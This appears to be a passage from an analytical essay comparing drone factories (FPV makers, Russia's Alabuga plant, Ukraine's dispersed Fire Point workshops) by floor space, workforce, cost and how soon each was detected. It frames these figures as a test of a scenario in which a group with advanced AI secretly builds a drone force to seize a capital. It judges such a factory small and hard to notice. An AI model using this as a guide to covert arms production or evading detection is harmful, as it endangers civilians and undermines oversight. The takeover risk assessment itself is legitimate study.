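The plant that the Ukrainian company Ukrspecsystems opened in February 2026 at Mildenhall, in the east of England, would use much more floor space per drone. It covers 11,000 square metres, according to the UK Defence Journal, and should make up to 1,000 drones a month when fully operational, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine opens drone factory in small British town* (2026). That would be 0.92 square metres for each drone made per year. But the company is known for fixed-wing reconnaissance aircraft such as the SHARK, which are bigger and more complicated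 than an FPV and so need much more floor space each.

| Producer | Floor, m² | Yearly output | m² per drone of yearly output | Drones per worker per day | Price | Time to reach the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyrii, one line | – | 40,000 (calculated, one shift) | – | 18 | – | – |
| Ukrainian Armored Vehicles | – | 240,000 (actual) | – | – | $500 with warhead | 5 months |
| Kyiv basement | 50 (a guess) | 1,200 (actual) | 0.04 | 1 to 2 | – | – |
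| Neros, old building, July 2025 | 1,400 | 18,000 (actual) | 0.08 | 8 or more | – | 16 months |
| Neros, new building, August 2026 | 23,226 | 62,000 (actual) | 0.37 | about 1, counting all employees | over $7,000 with warhead | still growing |
| Neros, new building, later | 23,226 | 1 million (capacity) | 0.023 | – | – | planned for 2028 |
| PDW, Alabama | 8,361 | 64,200 (capacity) | 0.13 | – | – | – |
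| Ukrspecsystems, Mildenhall | 11,000 | 12,000 (planned) | 0.92 | 0.1, counting up to 500 jobs | – | opened February 2026 |

The figure of about one drone a day per Neros employee is based on an output of 2,000 a month in late 2025 and a headcount of 88 in early 2026. The headcount comes from Robotics Press' *Neros Technologies*, which is a weak source. The figure is far below the eight or more per worker, presumably because most of Neros's staff don't assemble drones. The 500 jobs at Ukrspecsystems include apprenticeships and jobs at a test site.

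According to Sacra, Neros sold 14,000 drones with explosive payloads for over $100 million in September 2026, which is more than $7,000 each. The order came through Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme with about $1.1 billion to buy some 300,000 cheap attack drones by the end of 2027. That budget allows at most about $3,700 per drone, but most American-made FPVs cost multiples of $5,000, according to TechRadar. Neros avoids Chinese components, which probably explains part of the gap between its price and the Ukrainian price of $500. The average price in Ukraine is higher than $500 because the government also buys larger drones. In 2024 it contracted for 1.6 million drones of all types at an average of about 71,000 hryvnias, or $1,700.

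Assembly must take up very little of the floor in these plants. If each of the nine workers on Vyrii's line had ten square metres, the line would take up 90 square metres, or about 0.002 square metres per drone. That is roughly one thirty-fifth of what Neros used in its old building. The rest of the floor must be stores, test areas, offices and room to grow. A future factory could therefore make many more drones per square metre than today's plants without new technology, mostly by doing fewer other things on the same site.

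### Ten thousand drones

If each person assembled five drones a day by hand, 10,000 drones would take 2,000 person-days, or eight people working for a year. One line like Vyrii's would take 500 hours, which is about three months with one shift a day or three weeks around the clock. Ukrainian Armored Vehicles makes that many drones in two weeks, and by the British government's figure, Ukraine uses that many in a day and a half.

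At the ratios of floor space to output in Neros's old building and at PDW, a plant that made 10,000 drones in a year would need about 800 to 1,300 square metres. The 1,000 square metres assumed earlier for the electricity estimate falls in that range. The drones would cost about $5 million at the Ukrainian price and a little over $70 million at the American one.

In Davidson's secret route, robots do the factory work so that no employee can report it. At this scale the robots hardly matter, because nine people could do the assembly in three months. Any of them could still report it, but a small group could choose them carefully. This makes a secret factory more plausible than his argument suggests, and the factory is not a serious obstacle to a force of 10,000 drones, with or without advanced AI. Any serious obstacle would have to be in something the 500 hours don't include.

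Ukrainian companies make only 14 per cent of the electric motors in their own FPVs and still rely heavily on China for parts. Even in wartime, TAF had to get permits to import, store and sell explosives before it could sell its drones with warheads, according to Odessa Journal's *TAF Drones production in Ukraine expands its team*. Finished drones also need flight tests. The Kyiv workshop tests them indoors, inside a metal frame, but Vyrii uses a field outside the city, where the noise carries.

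Getting the production line to work also takes time, and not every company manages it. Neros received an extra order for 800 drones because some competitors had missed their production deadlines. A secret project could run into the same problems and would find it harder to ask a supplier for help.

Many of the 10,000 drones would also fail. Nieczypor and Matuszak's *Game of drones* (Centre for Eastern Studies, Warsaw, October 2025) estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, largely because of armour and radio jamming. At that rate, 10,000 drones would destroy 2,000 to 4,000 targets. A capital taken by surprise would have less jamming than the front line, at least on the first day. But if the army fought back, 10,000 drones would supply four brigades for a month, at the Ukrainian rate of about 2,500 FPVs per brigade.

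FPVs are also poorly suited to holding a capital. The earlier estimate of 2,400 to 35,000 drones assumed half an hour of flight for every hour and a half of charging. FPVs usually fly for 10 to 20 minutes, according to Glavcom. With 15 minutes of flight and the same hour and a half of charging, watching one place continuously would take seven drones instead of four, which would raise the estimate to between 4,200 and about 60,000. Camera drones with bigger batteries would do this job better, and a group might buy them. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024.

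### How far they fly without a pilot

Nearly all these production figures are for drones that need a pilot. An autonomous force would have no pilots, so it matters a great deal how much of the flight can already be automated.

In October 2025 the software could steer a drone for the last few hundred metres of its flight. The pilot flies the drone close to the target and selects it, and the software then recognises the target in the camera image and steers towards it. Once locked on, the drone no longer needs its radio link, which helps because jamming is worst near the target. Nieczypor and Matuszak thought the technology needed more work before armies could deploy it widely. The video from cheap cameras was often too poor for the software to identify and follow a target, and the software could not reliably hit a weak spot, such as the vulnerable part of a tank. They thought Ukraine had probably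 used the technology to some extent in the attack on Russian strategic bombers in mid-2025.

TAF's founder described plans for a drone that locks on to its target from 400 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in about 14 seconds. For the rest of a 10- or 20-minute flight, a person navigates, searches for a target and decides whether to attack it. Software that did all of this would also have to tell soldiers from bystanders in a city, and friendly units from hostile ones, perhaps with satellite navigation jammed.

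Both armies' purchases suggest that they do not yet trust software to handle the whole flight. Many of their newer FPVs trail a thin optical fibre that carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so they cannot be jammed. Such drones cost more, need larger batteries and carry less explosive. In late 2025 they made up 30 to 50 per cent of the FPVs in some Russian units and about 15 per cent of Ukraine's, according to Euromaidan Press. In 2026 the price of fibre rose so fast that Ukraine's government created a way to adjust the value of existing contracts, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). An army that could buy reliable autonomous drones would have less reason to pay extra for a cable, although armies may also buy cable because it keeps the picture clear behind hills and inside buildings.

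Companies expect this to change soon. In an August 2026 announcement on VCAonline, Neros said that Archer AI, an autonomous version of its drone, would be in combat by the end of the year and that the company would keep making the manually flown version. Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to develop swarms of AI drones using battlefield data. In 2025, Ukrainian engineers were working on drones that communicate with each other and make decisions without human input. None of this shows that a drone can do the whole job on its own yet.

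Autonomy is also the area where today's drones are least useful for predicting what a group with much better AI could do. A company with hundreds of millions of AI engineers would have its biggest advantage in software, which needs no factory space. The software would still have to run on a chip small and cheap enough for a $500 drone, work with the camera's images, and be proven in real flights. The group would also lack the combat data that Ukraine shares with its allies, though simulation might replace some of it.

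If the software were not good enough to replace pilots, launching 1,000 of the group's 10,000 drones at once would take 1,000 pilots, more than a hundred times the number of people on the assembly line that built the drones.

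## Long-range drones from one site: Russia's Alabuga plant

FPVs cannot fly far enough to bombard a country. That takes long-range strike drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on the target. Russia's standard model is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136. It is propeller-driven, with a reported range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a warhead of up to 90 kilograms. Russia builds it in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, an industrial park outside the city of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

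Outsiders know more about the Alabuga plant than about any other drone factory. Analysts have measured its buildings in satellite images, leaked documents show how many people it planned to employ, and Ukrainian intelligence regularly estimates its output.

### Four halls and the buildings around them

In *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, published in March 2026, three analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington compared satellite images of the site from 2021 to February 2026. They believe that final assembly started in two halls of 38,000 square metres each. Construction of both began in March 2021 for a different project, which Russia then redirected. In 2024 two more halls, of 22,300 and 19,300 square metres, went up immediately to the west. Covered walkways link them to the original pair, and in February 2025 the plant extended its security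 wall to enclose all four. Together the halls cover 117,600 square metres.

These areas were measured from above, but a figure based on leaked papers and public information suggests that the halls mostly have a single storey. *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) puts one of the original halls at 40,000 square metres, within about 5 per cent of the CSIS measurement. It also reports that a second company, Albatross, was using 2,500 square metres of that hall to make a small reconnaissance drone.

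| Buildings | Area, m² | Construction began | Outside complete | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two original assembly halls | 76,000 | March 2021 | April 2022 | September 2023 |
| Two western assembly halls | 41,600 | March 2024 | September 2024 | – |
| Hall one kilometre to the north-west | 38,500 | August 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Three warehouse-type buildings to the north | 52,200 | February 2023 | September 2023 | about June 2024 |
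| Second hall to the north-west | 21,000 | November 2023 | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Hall across the access road | 22,800 | April 2024 | July 2024 | – |
| Four warehouses to the west | 71,200 | April 2025 | February 2026 | – |

The supporting buildings in the table cover 205,700 square metres, or 1.7 square metres for every square metre of assembly hall. Without the four newest warehouses, the ratio is 1.1. Both figures are minimums, because CSIS gives no area for two other groups of buildings east of the halls. The CSIS analysts think the supporting buildings are probably used to make engines, guidance systems and other components, and for training and storage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that has followed the plant since 2022, believes that one building near the main halls makes piston engines. Some of this space is therefore used to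 make parts that most FPV makers would buy.

CSIS also gives a far larger area for the whole complex, 2.82 square kilometres, with up to 116 buildings. The industrial buildings in the table add up to only about 11 per cent of that area, and the complex also includes dormitories and car parks, one of which covers 43,000 square metres. Figures for the zone as a whole are even less useful for estimating assembly floor, because the zone also houses dozens of other businesses. According to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares*, the zone grew by 3.4 square kilometres in the year to May 2026, which is more than the area of the entire drone complex.

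### How many of the 5,500 are decoys

The CSIS analysts say that imagery alone cannot confirm how many drones the plant makes or which models. They cite reports of more than 5,500 units a month, a figure that Egypt Independent attributes to Ukraine's Defence Intelligence and that seems to date from 2025. Ukraine has reason to want its allies alarmed, but it also has the wreckage and counts the launches, so a large exaggeration would be hard to sustain.

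About half of the 5,500 are probably decoys. *Russia produces over 5,000 Shaheds per month, marking fivefold increase* reports that Ukrainian intelligence told Forbes Ukraine in late May 2025 that Russia was making about 2,700 Geran-2s and 2,500 decoys a month. Their total, 5,200, matches the monthly output that Kyiv Independent's *Russia's 'largest and most secret' drone factory showcased in Kremlin-media propaganda video* gives for Alabuga in May. By September the estimate for the Geran-2 was still at most 2,700 a month, with decoys counted separately (Diakonov 2025, *Russia ramps up Shahed drone production to 2,700 per month*).

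The usual decoy, the Gerbera, looks like a Geran on radar. It is made of plywood and foam and costs about a tenth as much, according to the Kyiv Independent. Alabuga makes both, as RNZ (2025) reported, so the decoys take up some of its floor space.

Russia's national totals include drones from another plant. The target for 2025, again according to Ukrainian intelligence, was 40,000 Geran-2s, about 34,000 Gerberas and 5,700 Garpiya-1s, which are strike drones similar to the Geran-2 (Espreso, 2025). Espreso connected the Garpiya with the Kupol factory in Izhevsk, so attributing the whole total to Alabuga would somewhat overstate how productive its halls are.

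### Floor per drone

At 5,500 a month, the plant makes 66,000 drones and decoys a year, or one for every 1.8 square metres of assembly hall. Counting only the drones doubles the area per drone.

| Output counted | Drones a year | m² per drone, assembly halls | m² per drone, with the supporting buildings in use by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2s and decoys, 2025 | 66,000 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Geran-2s only, 2025 | 32,400 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
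| Geran-2s, January to September 2024 | 7,680 | 9.9 (two halls) | – |

The figure for Geran-2s alone is the better guide for a group that wanted working weapons, although it is slightly too high because the decoys also need some room. A decoy costs a tenth as much as a Geran-2. If it also takes a tenth of the floor space, each Geran-2 needs about 3.3 square metres, which is 25 to 40 times the 0.08 to 0.13 square metres that an FPV takes in the American plants. Much of the difference must come from the Geran-2's larger size and from work that FPV assemblers don't do, such as building airframes.

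In January 2023 Albatross announced plans to make 1,000 reconnaissance drones a year at Alabuga by 2037, on a final production area of 2,200 square metres. That is 2.2 square metres for each drone made per year, the same order of magnitude as the figure above. This is only a small check, because it is a plan and for a different aircraft.

The 2024 row uses the Kyiv Independent's figure of 5,760 drones in nine months. The plant was then using nearly three times as much assembly floor per Geran-2 as it did a year later. It had probably opened large halls before it had the people and parts to fill them, as there is no evidence that a new technique explains the change. Applying the later ratio to a new factory would therefore underestimate the floor it needs in its first year, or overestimate its output.

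In November 2026 Russia was launching long-range drones at a rate of 77,000 a year. If decoys made up the same share of launches as of Alabuga's output in 2025, building that many would take about 137,000 square metres of assembly hall, slightly more than Alabuga's four halls have now. Supporting buildings would bring the total to roughly 290,000 square metres. Ukraine had not given in to that rate of attack, so a bombardment force built in this way would need a plant at least as large as Alabuga.

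At the earlier working figure of 200 kWh per square metre of floor space a year, the assembly halls and supporting buildings in use at Alabuga by August 2025 would consume about 50 million kWh annually, as much as 4,700 American homes. Actual consumption is probably higher, because the plant also makes composite airframes and dries them in heated chambers.

### The people who build them

In December 2022 the project had filled 16 of the 479 posts it needed, according to a leaked letter from one of Alabuga's deputy directors. A month later almost three-quarters were still vacant. Plans from early 2023 called for more than 1,100 people on each daytime shift, including designers, managers and support staff as well as production workers.

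Alabuga filled the gap mainly with teenagers and young women. It planned to draw more than 70 per cent of the day shift from two recruitment programmes, one for Russian students at a technical college inside the zone and the other for young women from abroad, mostly from Africa. Recruiters for the second programme often hid what the work was. For the simplest airframe work, the plant planned to put eight trainees under two senior specialists and a lead. Faragasso and Albright write that inexperienced people could learn many of these steps quickly on the job. The plant still needed some expertise, so it sent about 100 students to Iran for two months in spring 2023 to learn how to make the airframe.

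The plant does not publish the size of its workforce, so estimates start from its dormitories. The CSIS analysts counted 67 finished housing blocks that could hold about 20,000 workers, or roughly 300 per block. prm.ua quotes an estimate by David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, of up to 40,000 once construction is finished. All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026) puts the capacity at 71,000.

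These estimates may differ mainly because they include different blocks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* reports 244 more accommodation buildings under construction, which would hold about 73,000 people at 300 each. Dormitory space is also an uncertain guide to staffing, because some blocks may be half empty, some residents may work for other companies in the zone, and some workers may live in Yelabuga. CSIS notes that imagery cannot show the workers' nationality or what they do. Imagery therefore cannot confirm the reports of North Korean labour, which range from 7,000 to 25,000 people.

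If 20,000 people worked at the plant in two 12-hour shifts, each shift would have at most 10,000, about nine times the number in the 2023 plan. Output, excluding decoys, has grown by a similar factor. The original plan was for 310 drones a month, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), and by 2025 the plant was making about 2,700 Geran-2s a month. On these rough numbers, the labour needed per drone has hardly fallen. The comparison probably understates the plant's progress, because it leaves out decoys and the plant now makes more of its own parts.

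Wages are a small part of the plant's costs. In 2024 Alabuga advertised jobs for people with no experience at about $1,000 a month. At that rate 20,000 workers would cost $240 million a year, about a tenth of what the plant's 2025 output would be worth at the prices Ukrainian intelligence reports. Replacing the workers with robots would therefore save relatively little money, but the plant would no longer need dormitories or recruiting campaigns in dozens of countries.

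### What each drone costs

Most published figures for the Geran-2 are prices Russia paid, while others are estimates of what it costs to make. Iran first asked for more than $370,000 per drone, according to leaked papers described in Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K*. The price fell to $290,000 for an order of 2,000 and to about $193,000 for 6,000. Russia reportedly paid Iran $1.7 billion, partly in gold bars, according to *Alabuga Drone Plant* (Seltzer and Caves, 2024). At the lowest price, 6,000 drones would have cost about $1.2 billion, so the rest may have paid for technology, equipment and training.

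The drones were supposed to cost $48,000 each to make in Russia. Upgrades had raised that to about $80,000 by April 2024. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia paid an average of $200,000 per drone in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. The drop is probably real, but part of it comes from switching from buying drones to making them, so it overstates the factory's gains in efficiency.

At $70,000 each, a year's output of 32,400 Geran-2s would cost about $2.3 billion, and the decoys would add perhaps $200 million. By comparison, 10,000 FPVs cost $5 million at the Ukrainian price.

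### The change to jets in 2026

The slow Geran-2 became easier to stop as Ukraine built cheap interceptor drones, so Russia fitted jet engines. The Geran-3, a Geran-2 airframe with a Chinese turbojet, first appeared in large numbers in July 2025. Its successor, the Geran-4, has a stronger airframe and cruises at 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, compared with about 180 for the propeller-driven Geran-2. The Geran-5 looks more like a cruise missile and carries a 90-kilogram warhead.

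Ukrainian intelligence told the outlet Militarnyi that by August 2026 Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month and had stopped making the Geran-3. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* that both jets are in serial assembly at Alabuga and that production of the Geran-2 continues. Alabuga thus went from its first jet model to mass production of the replacements in about a year, while keeping the older line running. The change coincided with more construction, which began in May and was visible on satellite images by early July.

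The jet-powered drones cost more than the Geran-2. Each engine costs $35,000 to $40,000, at least half the price of a whole Geran-2, and 3,000 engines a month would cost $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion a year. Russia buys all of the engines from China.

The floor area per jet is harder to estimate. If the four halls had made nothing else, each jet would have taken up 3.3 square metres, but they were also making Geran-2s and decoys. Russia's production plans for 2026 don't give the floor area per jet either. According to Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones*, Russia planned to make 11,000 attack drones of all kinds in August, including decoys and the Garpiya. Ukrainian intelligence puts the plan for the whole year at 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys. If Alabuga made all 60,000 in its four halls, each would take up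 2.0 square metres, less than in 2025. The figure would be higher if the new buildings were counted or if some of the drones were made elsewhere.

### From empty shell to production

| Date | At the plant | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | The two original halls are largely complete on the outside | – |
| August 2022 | Paving starts and trucks deliver equipment | – |
| November 2022 | Russia and Iran finalise the production deal early in the month | Press reports of the deal on 19 and 21 November |
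| January 2023 | An Iranian delegation visits | The Wall Street Journal names the city on 5 February |
| June 2023 | Work on a security wall starts over the summer, and the first assembly is probably under way | The White House names the zone and releases satellite images on 9 June |
| September 2023 | The wall is finished and regular production is under way | – |
| December 2023 | – | First US and EU sanctions on companies linked to the plant |
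| September 2024 | Two more halls are complete, and the plant reaches its target of 6,000 drones a year early | – |
| February 2026 | The four halls are active, and four new warehouses are complete on the outside | – |
| August 2026 | About 3,000 jet-powered drones a month | – |

The CSIS analysts think the work in August 2022 was probably the start of fitting out the halls for drones. That would be three months before the deal that brought the drones to Alabuga, and it would conflict with the "empty site" that an Iranian delegation reportedly saw in January 2023. The August work may simply have been the finishing of an ordinary industrial building whose purpose became clear only later. If so, the conversion took about ten months, from the deal in November 2022 to regular production in September 2023.

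Those ten months were possible because the building shells already existed. The buildings to the north and north-west, which Alabuga built on open ground, took 16 to 21 months in total, with 7 to 11 months to enclose them and another 9 to 12 months to start operating. A company that already owned a large, empty hall would have the same advantage, and observers would have less construction to notice.

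*Iran will help Russia build drones for Ukraine war, Western officials say* (Warrick, Mekhennet and Nakashima, 2022) reported Russia's drone deal with Iran in the Washington Post on 19 November 2022, roughly two weeks after officials had finalised it in Iran. The article drew on intelligence that Western security agencies had seen. Two days later, CNN's *Russia will build attack drones for Ukraine war* (Atwood, 2022) reported an assessment by a country that closely watches Iran's weapons programme. Both disclosures relied on intelligence about an agreement between two governments, one of them already under close watch, so neither depended on imagery or on anyone finding a factory.

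The deal became public before the building was identified. On 23 February 2023, more than two weeks after the Wall Street Journal named Yelabuga, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) published the results of their search for the site. They pointed to Albatross, which had just moved into the zone, but found no public link between it and Iran. They also saw no significant security in the available satellite images, the latest from April 2022. They were very close, because Albatross shared a hall with the Shahed project, but they could not confirm the site.

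On 9 June 2023 the White House released satellite images from April that showed two buildings in the Alabuga zone and said the plant could be fully operational early in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Is Building an Attack-Drone Factory With Iranian Supplies, US Says* (2023). By July the plant had already assembled about 300 drones from airframes made on the site, in addition to 600 that Iran had delivered complete.

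The first press reports came about ten months before regular production, the city was named seven months before, and the White House made its announcement three months before. Satellite images gave less notice than the intelligence did. The wall and the nets over the roofs, which showed that something in the halls needed protecting, appeared in the summer of 2023, when assembly was probably already starting. The clearest sign of activity came later, when the Institute for Science and International Security noticed that the two drone halls had far less snow on their roofs than other buildings nearby.

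The dates of operation are also somewhat uncertain, because the CSIS analysts infer them from vehicles, shipping containers and changes to the security wall. NV's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* similarly notes that images of the halls built in 2025 show when a roof is finished but not when the production line under it starts.

Early press coverage did not stop the plant from expanding. Governments first sanctioned companies connected with it in December 2023, 13 months after the Washington Post first reported on it, and by then it was already producing drones. Ukraine first attacked it in April 2024. By the time of Ukrainska Pravda's investigation, only three Ukrainian drone strikes on the plant had been recorded, and two had missed their targets. In May 2025, Alabuga was making almost nine times as many Geran-2s a month as it had originally planned.

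## Long-range drones from scattered workshops: Ukraine's Fire Point

Fire Point, Ukraine's largest maker of long-range strike drones, has spread its production over many sites, whereas Russia put nearly all of its Geran production in one place. In March 2026 Fire Point's co-founder and chief designer, Denys Shtilerman, said the company was making about 200 drones a day at more than 50 sites across the country (Khomenko 2026, *Ukraine Is Producing 200 Long-Range Strike Drones a Day*). That would be 73,000 a year, close to the rate at which Russia was launching long-range drones in November 2026.

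If this is true, a factory base for a bombardment force does not have to look like Alabuga. Russia has spent years trying to find and destroy these sites, so they are the closest thing to a real test of whether such a base can be hidden. But nearly all the production figures come from the company.

### From a dozen people to several thousand

Fire Point's founders were a film location scout, an IT entrepreneur and the owner of a concrete business, according to DroneXL. They began work on their main drone, the FP-1, in November 2022 with about a dozen people. The propeller-driven drone has a reported range of up to 1,600 kilometres and a warhead of 60 to 120 kilograms. A second model, the FP-2, carries a heavier warhead about 200 kilometres.

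Iryna Terekh, an architect who now runs Fire Point, joined in the summer of 2023, when it had 18 employees. Her first target was 30 drones a month, and by August 2025 the company was making about 100 a day, according to *This Ukrainian startup makes drones and soon, cruise missiles* (2025), an Associated Press report in Arab News. Growing from one drone a day to 100 in two years means doubling output every three to four months.

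| Date | Drones a day | Staff | Sites in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 1 (target) | 18 | – |
| August 2025 | 100 | – | dozens |
| December 2025 | up to 200 | 3,500 | – |
| March 2026 | 200 | 3,700 | more than 50 |
| June 2026 | 260 | – | – |
| July 2026 | "hundreds" | 6,000 | 83 |

The July figures come from an interview Terekh gave to The Guardian. The figure of 260 a day comes from a talk she gave in Paris, which UNN reported in *Как Fire Point помогает истощать российскую военную машину* (2026). Calcalist's *She was a furniture designer* puts the workforce higher still, at about 7,000.

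The drone is simple to make. Its airframe is mostly plywood, while Russia's Geran-2 has a carbon-fibre structure that is cured in large pressure ovens, according to Scroll.media's *Ukraine Produces 3,000 Long-Range FP-1 Drones Monthly*. Reporters from the Finnish broadcaster Yle compared a factory floor to a carpentry shop. Each FP-1 takes three days to build, according to UNITED24 Media's *How a Low-Cost Ukrainian Drone Became Russia’s Worst Long-Range Nightmare*. At 200 a day, about 600 would be under construction at any time, or 12 per site.

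In 2025 an FP-1 cost about $55,000. By July 2026 Terekh was giving a range of $55,000 to $75,000, according to Antena 3's *O ucraineană de 33 de ani conduce startup-ul de rachete*. The warhead had become heavier by then, which may explain part of the rise. At $55,000, an FP-1 is only about a fifth cheaper than Russia's equivalent, the Geran-2, which Ukrainian intelligence says cost $70,000 in 2025. Several reports say the FP-1 costs a third as much as the Russian drone, but they seem to be using the $193,000 that Iran once charged.

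Terekh says that 90 per cent of Fire Point's components come from Ukraine and that the company makes 70 per cent itself. It started building its own engines because foreign suppliers could not keep up. The Russian newspaper Izvestia's *Рыцарь в пушку* (2026), citing customs declarations, claims that a significant share of the parts comes from the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. Both claims can be true if the imported tenth includes some essential parts, and Terekh does not claim full independence from foreign materials.

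### 100 a day or 200?

The Ukrainian government's spending suggests a lower production rate than the company's figure. The Defence Ministry signed drone contracts with Fire Point worth 56.7 billion hryvnias in 2025 and 50.7 billion in 2026, according to a ministry letter described in Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони у 2026 р. замовило у Fire Point дрони*. At 42 hryvnias to the dollar and $55,000 a drone, that would buy about 46,500 drones, or 64 a day over the two years. Buying 200 a day for a year would cost $4 billion, about three times what the ministry ordered in either year.

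The ministry may not be the only customer, since Ukraine's security and intelligence services run their own drone operations. The FP-2 may also cost less than the FP-1, and the 2026 total may not cover the whole year. But some of the contracts run until 2028, so some of this money is for drones that haven't been built yet.

Russia's claims suggest the opposite. Its Defence Ministry says it shot down 122,000 Ukrainian drones in eleven months, or about 365 a day. Ukraine's General Staff credits the FP-1 with 59 per cent of long-range strike missions, according to DroneXL. If FP-1s also made up 59 per cent of the drones shot down, Russia would be shooting down more than 200 of them a day. But Russia has reason to exaggerate, and the FP-1's share of missions may differ from its share of drones.

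The average is probably somewhere between these two estimates. A rate of 100 a day is fairly easy to believe. Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day* gave the higher figure as "up to 200" in December 2025, so it may describe capacity or output on good days. Fire Point also paused large-scale production in 2026, so multiplying even an accurate daily rate by 365 would overstate that year's total.

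The company's forecasts are less trustworthy than its production figures. In autumn 2025 it promised to raise output of its Flamingo cruise missile to more than 2,000 a year. Ukraine fired only about 16 in the nine months after the first combat trials, according to Euromaidan Press' *Everyone doubted Ukraine’s Flamingo missile*. A Russian strike on the assembly line explains some of the shortfall, but the shortfall is still a reason for caution about Shtilerman's statement in March 2026 that Fire Point could "very quickly" double or triple its drone output.

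Auditors have checked Fire Point's contracts but have not published a production count. Alla Basalaieva, head of Ukraine's State Audit Service, said in July 2026 that the company had missed no deadlines and was delivering the goods, but that final results would come only after the last contracts end, according to Статус's *Глава Держаудитслужби повідомила результати перевірки контрактів з Fire Point* (2026). Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau is investigating whether the company inflated its prices and had improper political ties, which its managers deny. If the prices were inflated, the drone costs less than $55,000 to make, and a group building its own would spend less than these figures suggest.

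### What dispersal does to the footprint

Odessa Journal's *Fire Point* reports the same March interview but says there were more than 500 sites, with a total area of about 200,000 square metres. The 500 is probably a mistake, because other accounts of the interview say 50, and Terekh's later figure of 83 would make little sense if there had already been 500. Five hundred sites would also have averaged only about seven workers each, but a Guardian reporter saw dozens at one site. The floor area comes from this one report, so it is less certain than the headcount.

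| | Alabuga, 2025 | Fire Point at 200 a day | Fire Point at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike drones a year | 32,400 | 73,000 | 36,500 |
| Sites | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Total floor, m² | 252,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| m² per drone of yearly output | 7.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Workers | 20,000 (from dormitory space) | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Workers for each drone made per day | 225 | 19 | 37 |
| Floor per site, m² | 252,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
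| Drones per site per day | 89 | 4 | 2 |

Fire Point's total floor area is about four-fifths of Alabuga's, though the comparison is rough because Alabuga also makes decoys and Fire Point also makes missiles. Dispersal has therefore split up the floor space without making it much smaller. An average Fire Point site has 4,000 square metres of floor and about 74 workers, while one of Alabuga's two original halls is nearly ten times as large. At the earlier working figure of 200 kWh per square metre, each site would use about as much electricity as 75 American homes.

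The gap in labour is harder to explain. Even at 100 drones a day, Fire Point would need only a sixth as many workers per drone as Alabuga. A plywood airframe takes less work than a composite one, and the figure for Alabuga may include people who work elsewhere. But Fire Point says it makes most of its own components, which should require more workers. The gap is therefore another reason to doubt the figure of 200 drones a day.

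The averages also hide differences between sites. OKDIARIO's *A Ukrainian drone maker went from zero to 100 long-range drones* reports that Yle's journalists learned one plant could build about 3,000 drones a month. That is half the claimed national output. The network may therefore consist of a few large assembly halls supplied by many small workshops. If so, the halls would be much easier to find than the 4,000-square-metre average suggests.

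Shtilerman says that Fire Point duplicates every process so that workers from a destroyed workshop can move to a backup site the next day. Some of the 200,000 square metres must therefore be spare or hold idle equipment. Splitting up production also means that parts have to travel between sites and that more drivers, landlords and suppliers come into contact with the work. In October 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Подполье* (2026), citing an anonymous source in the pro-Russian underground, claimed that transport between 70 assembly points had slowed the company and raised its costs. Higher transport costs are plausible, but the source may not know how large the increase was.

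Fire Point decided against underground factories because, according to Shtilerman, their construction would be easy to detect and a single strike could destroy everything. The company has strong reasons to hide its production, so its judgment that digging would be too visible is relevant to whether a secret army could hide its factories underground.

### What Russia has found

Russian strikes had destroyed two large Fire Point production facilities by December 2025, Terekh told the BBC, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Flamingo missile manufacturer tells about losses and pressure on Ukraine’s defense industry* (2025). She said the company had still delivered every contract without a day's delay. In February 2026 President Zelensky said a strike had destroyed a large Flamingo production line, and that the company had since moved it and resumed work, according to UNN's *Ukraine has few Flamingo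 missiles*. He may have been referring to one of these two sites. In another interview he confirmed that the strike had delayed missile production, which shows that dispersal did not protect every product equally.

Russia claimed more hits later in the year. Its Defence Ministry said on 8 August that it had struck a Kyiv plant making Flamingo components and warheads, according to Sputnik's *Plant Producing Warheads for Flamingo Missiles Hit in Kiev* (2026). Three weeks later it claimed a strike on a chemical site near the city, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Deep in Kiev Region, Obliterating Flamingo Rocket Chemical Plant* (2026). Soon afterwards, the Russian site Life.ru reported that it had claimed another hit on a missile plant in Kyiv, and in September Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported a strike on a Fire Point warehouse of drone parts. Ukraine has not confirmed these claims, and they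 do not show how much production stopped.

If all the known and claimed strikes are counted, Russia has hit perhaps six or seven of the 83 sites. It may have found others that it has not attacked, and Ukraine has reason to keep quiet about damage. Most of these targets were connected with missiles. Missile plants may be easier to find, because a Flamingo is 14 metres long and needs a bigger hall than an FP-1 drone. But Russia also has a stronger motive to attack missile plants, so the pattern does not prove that small drone workshops are harder to find.

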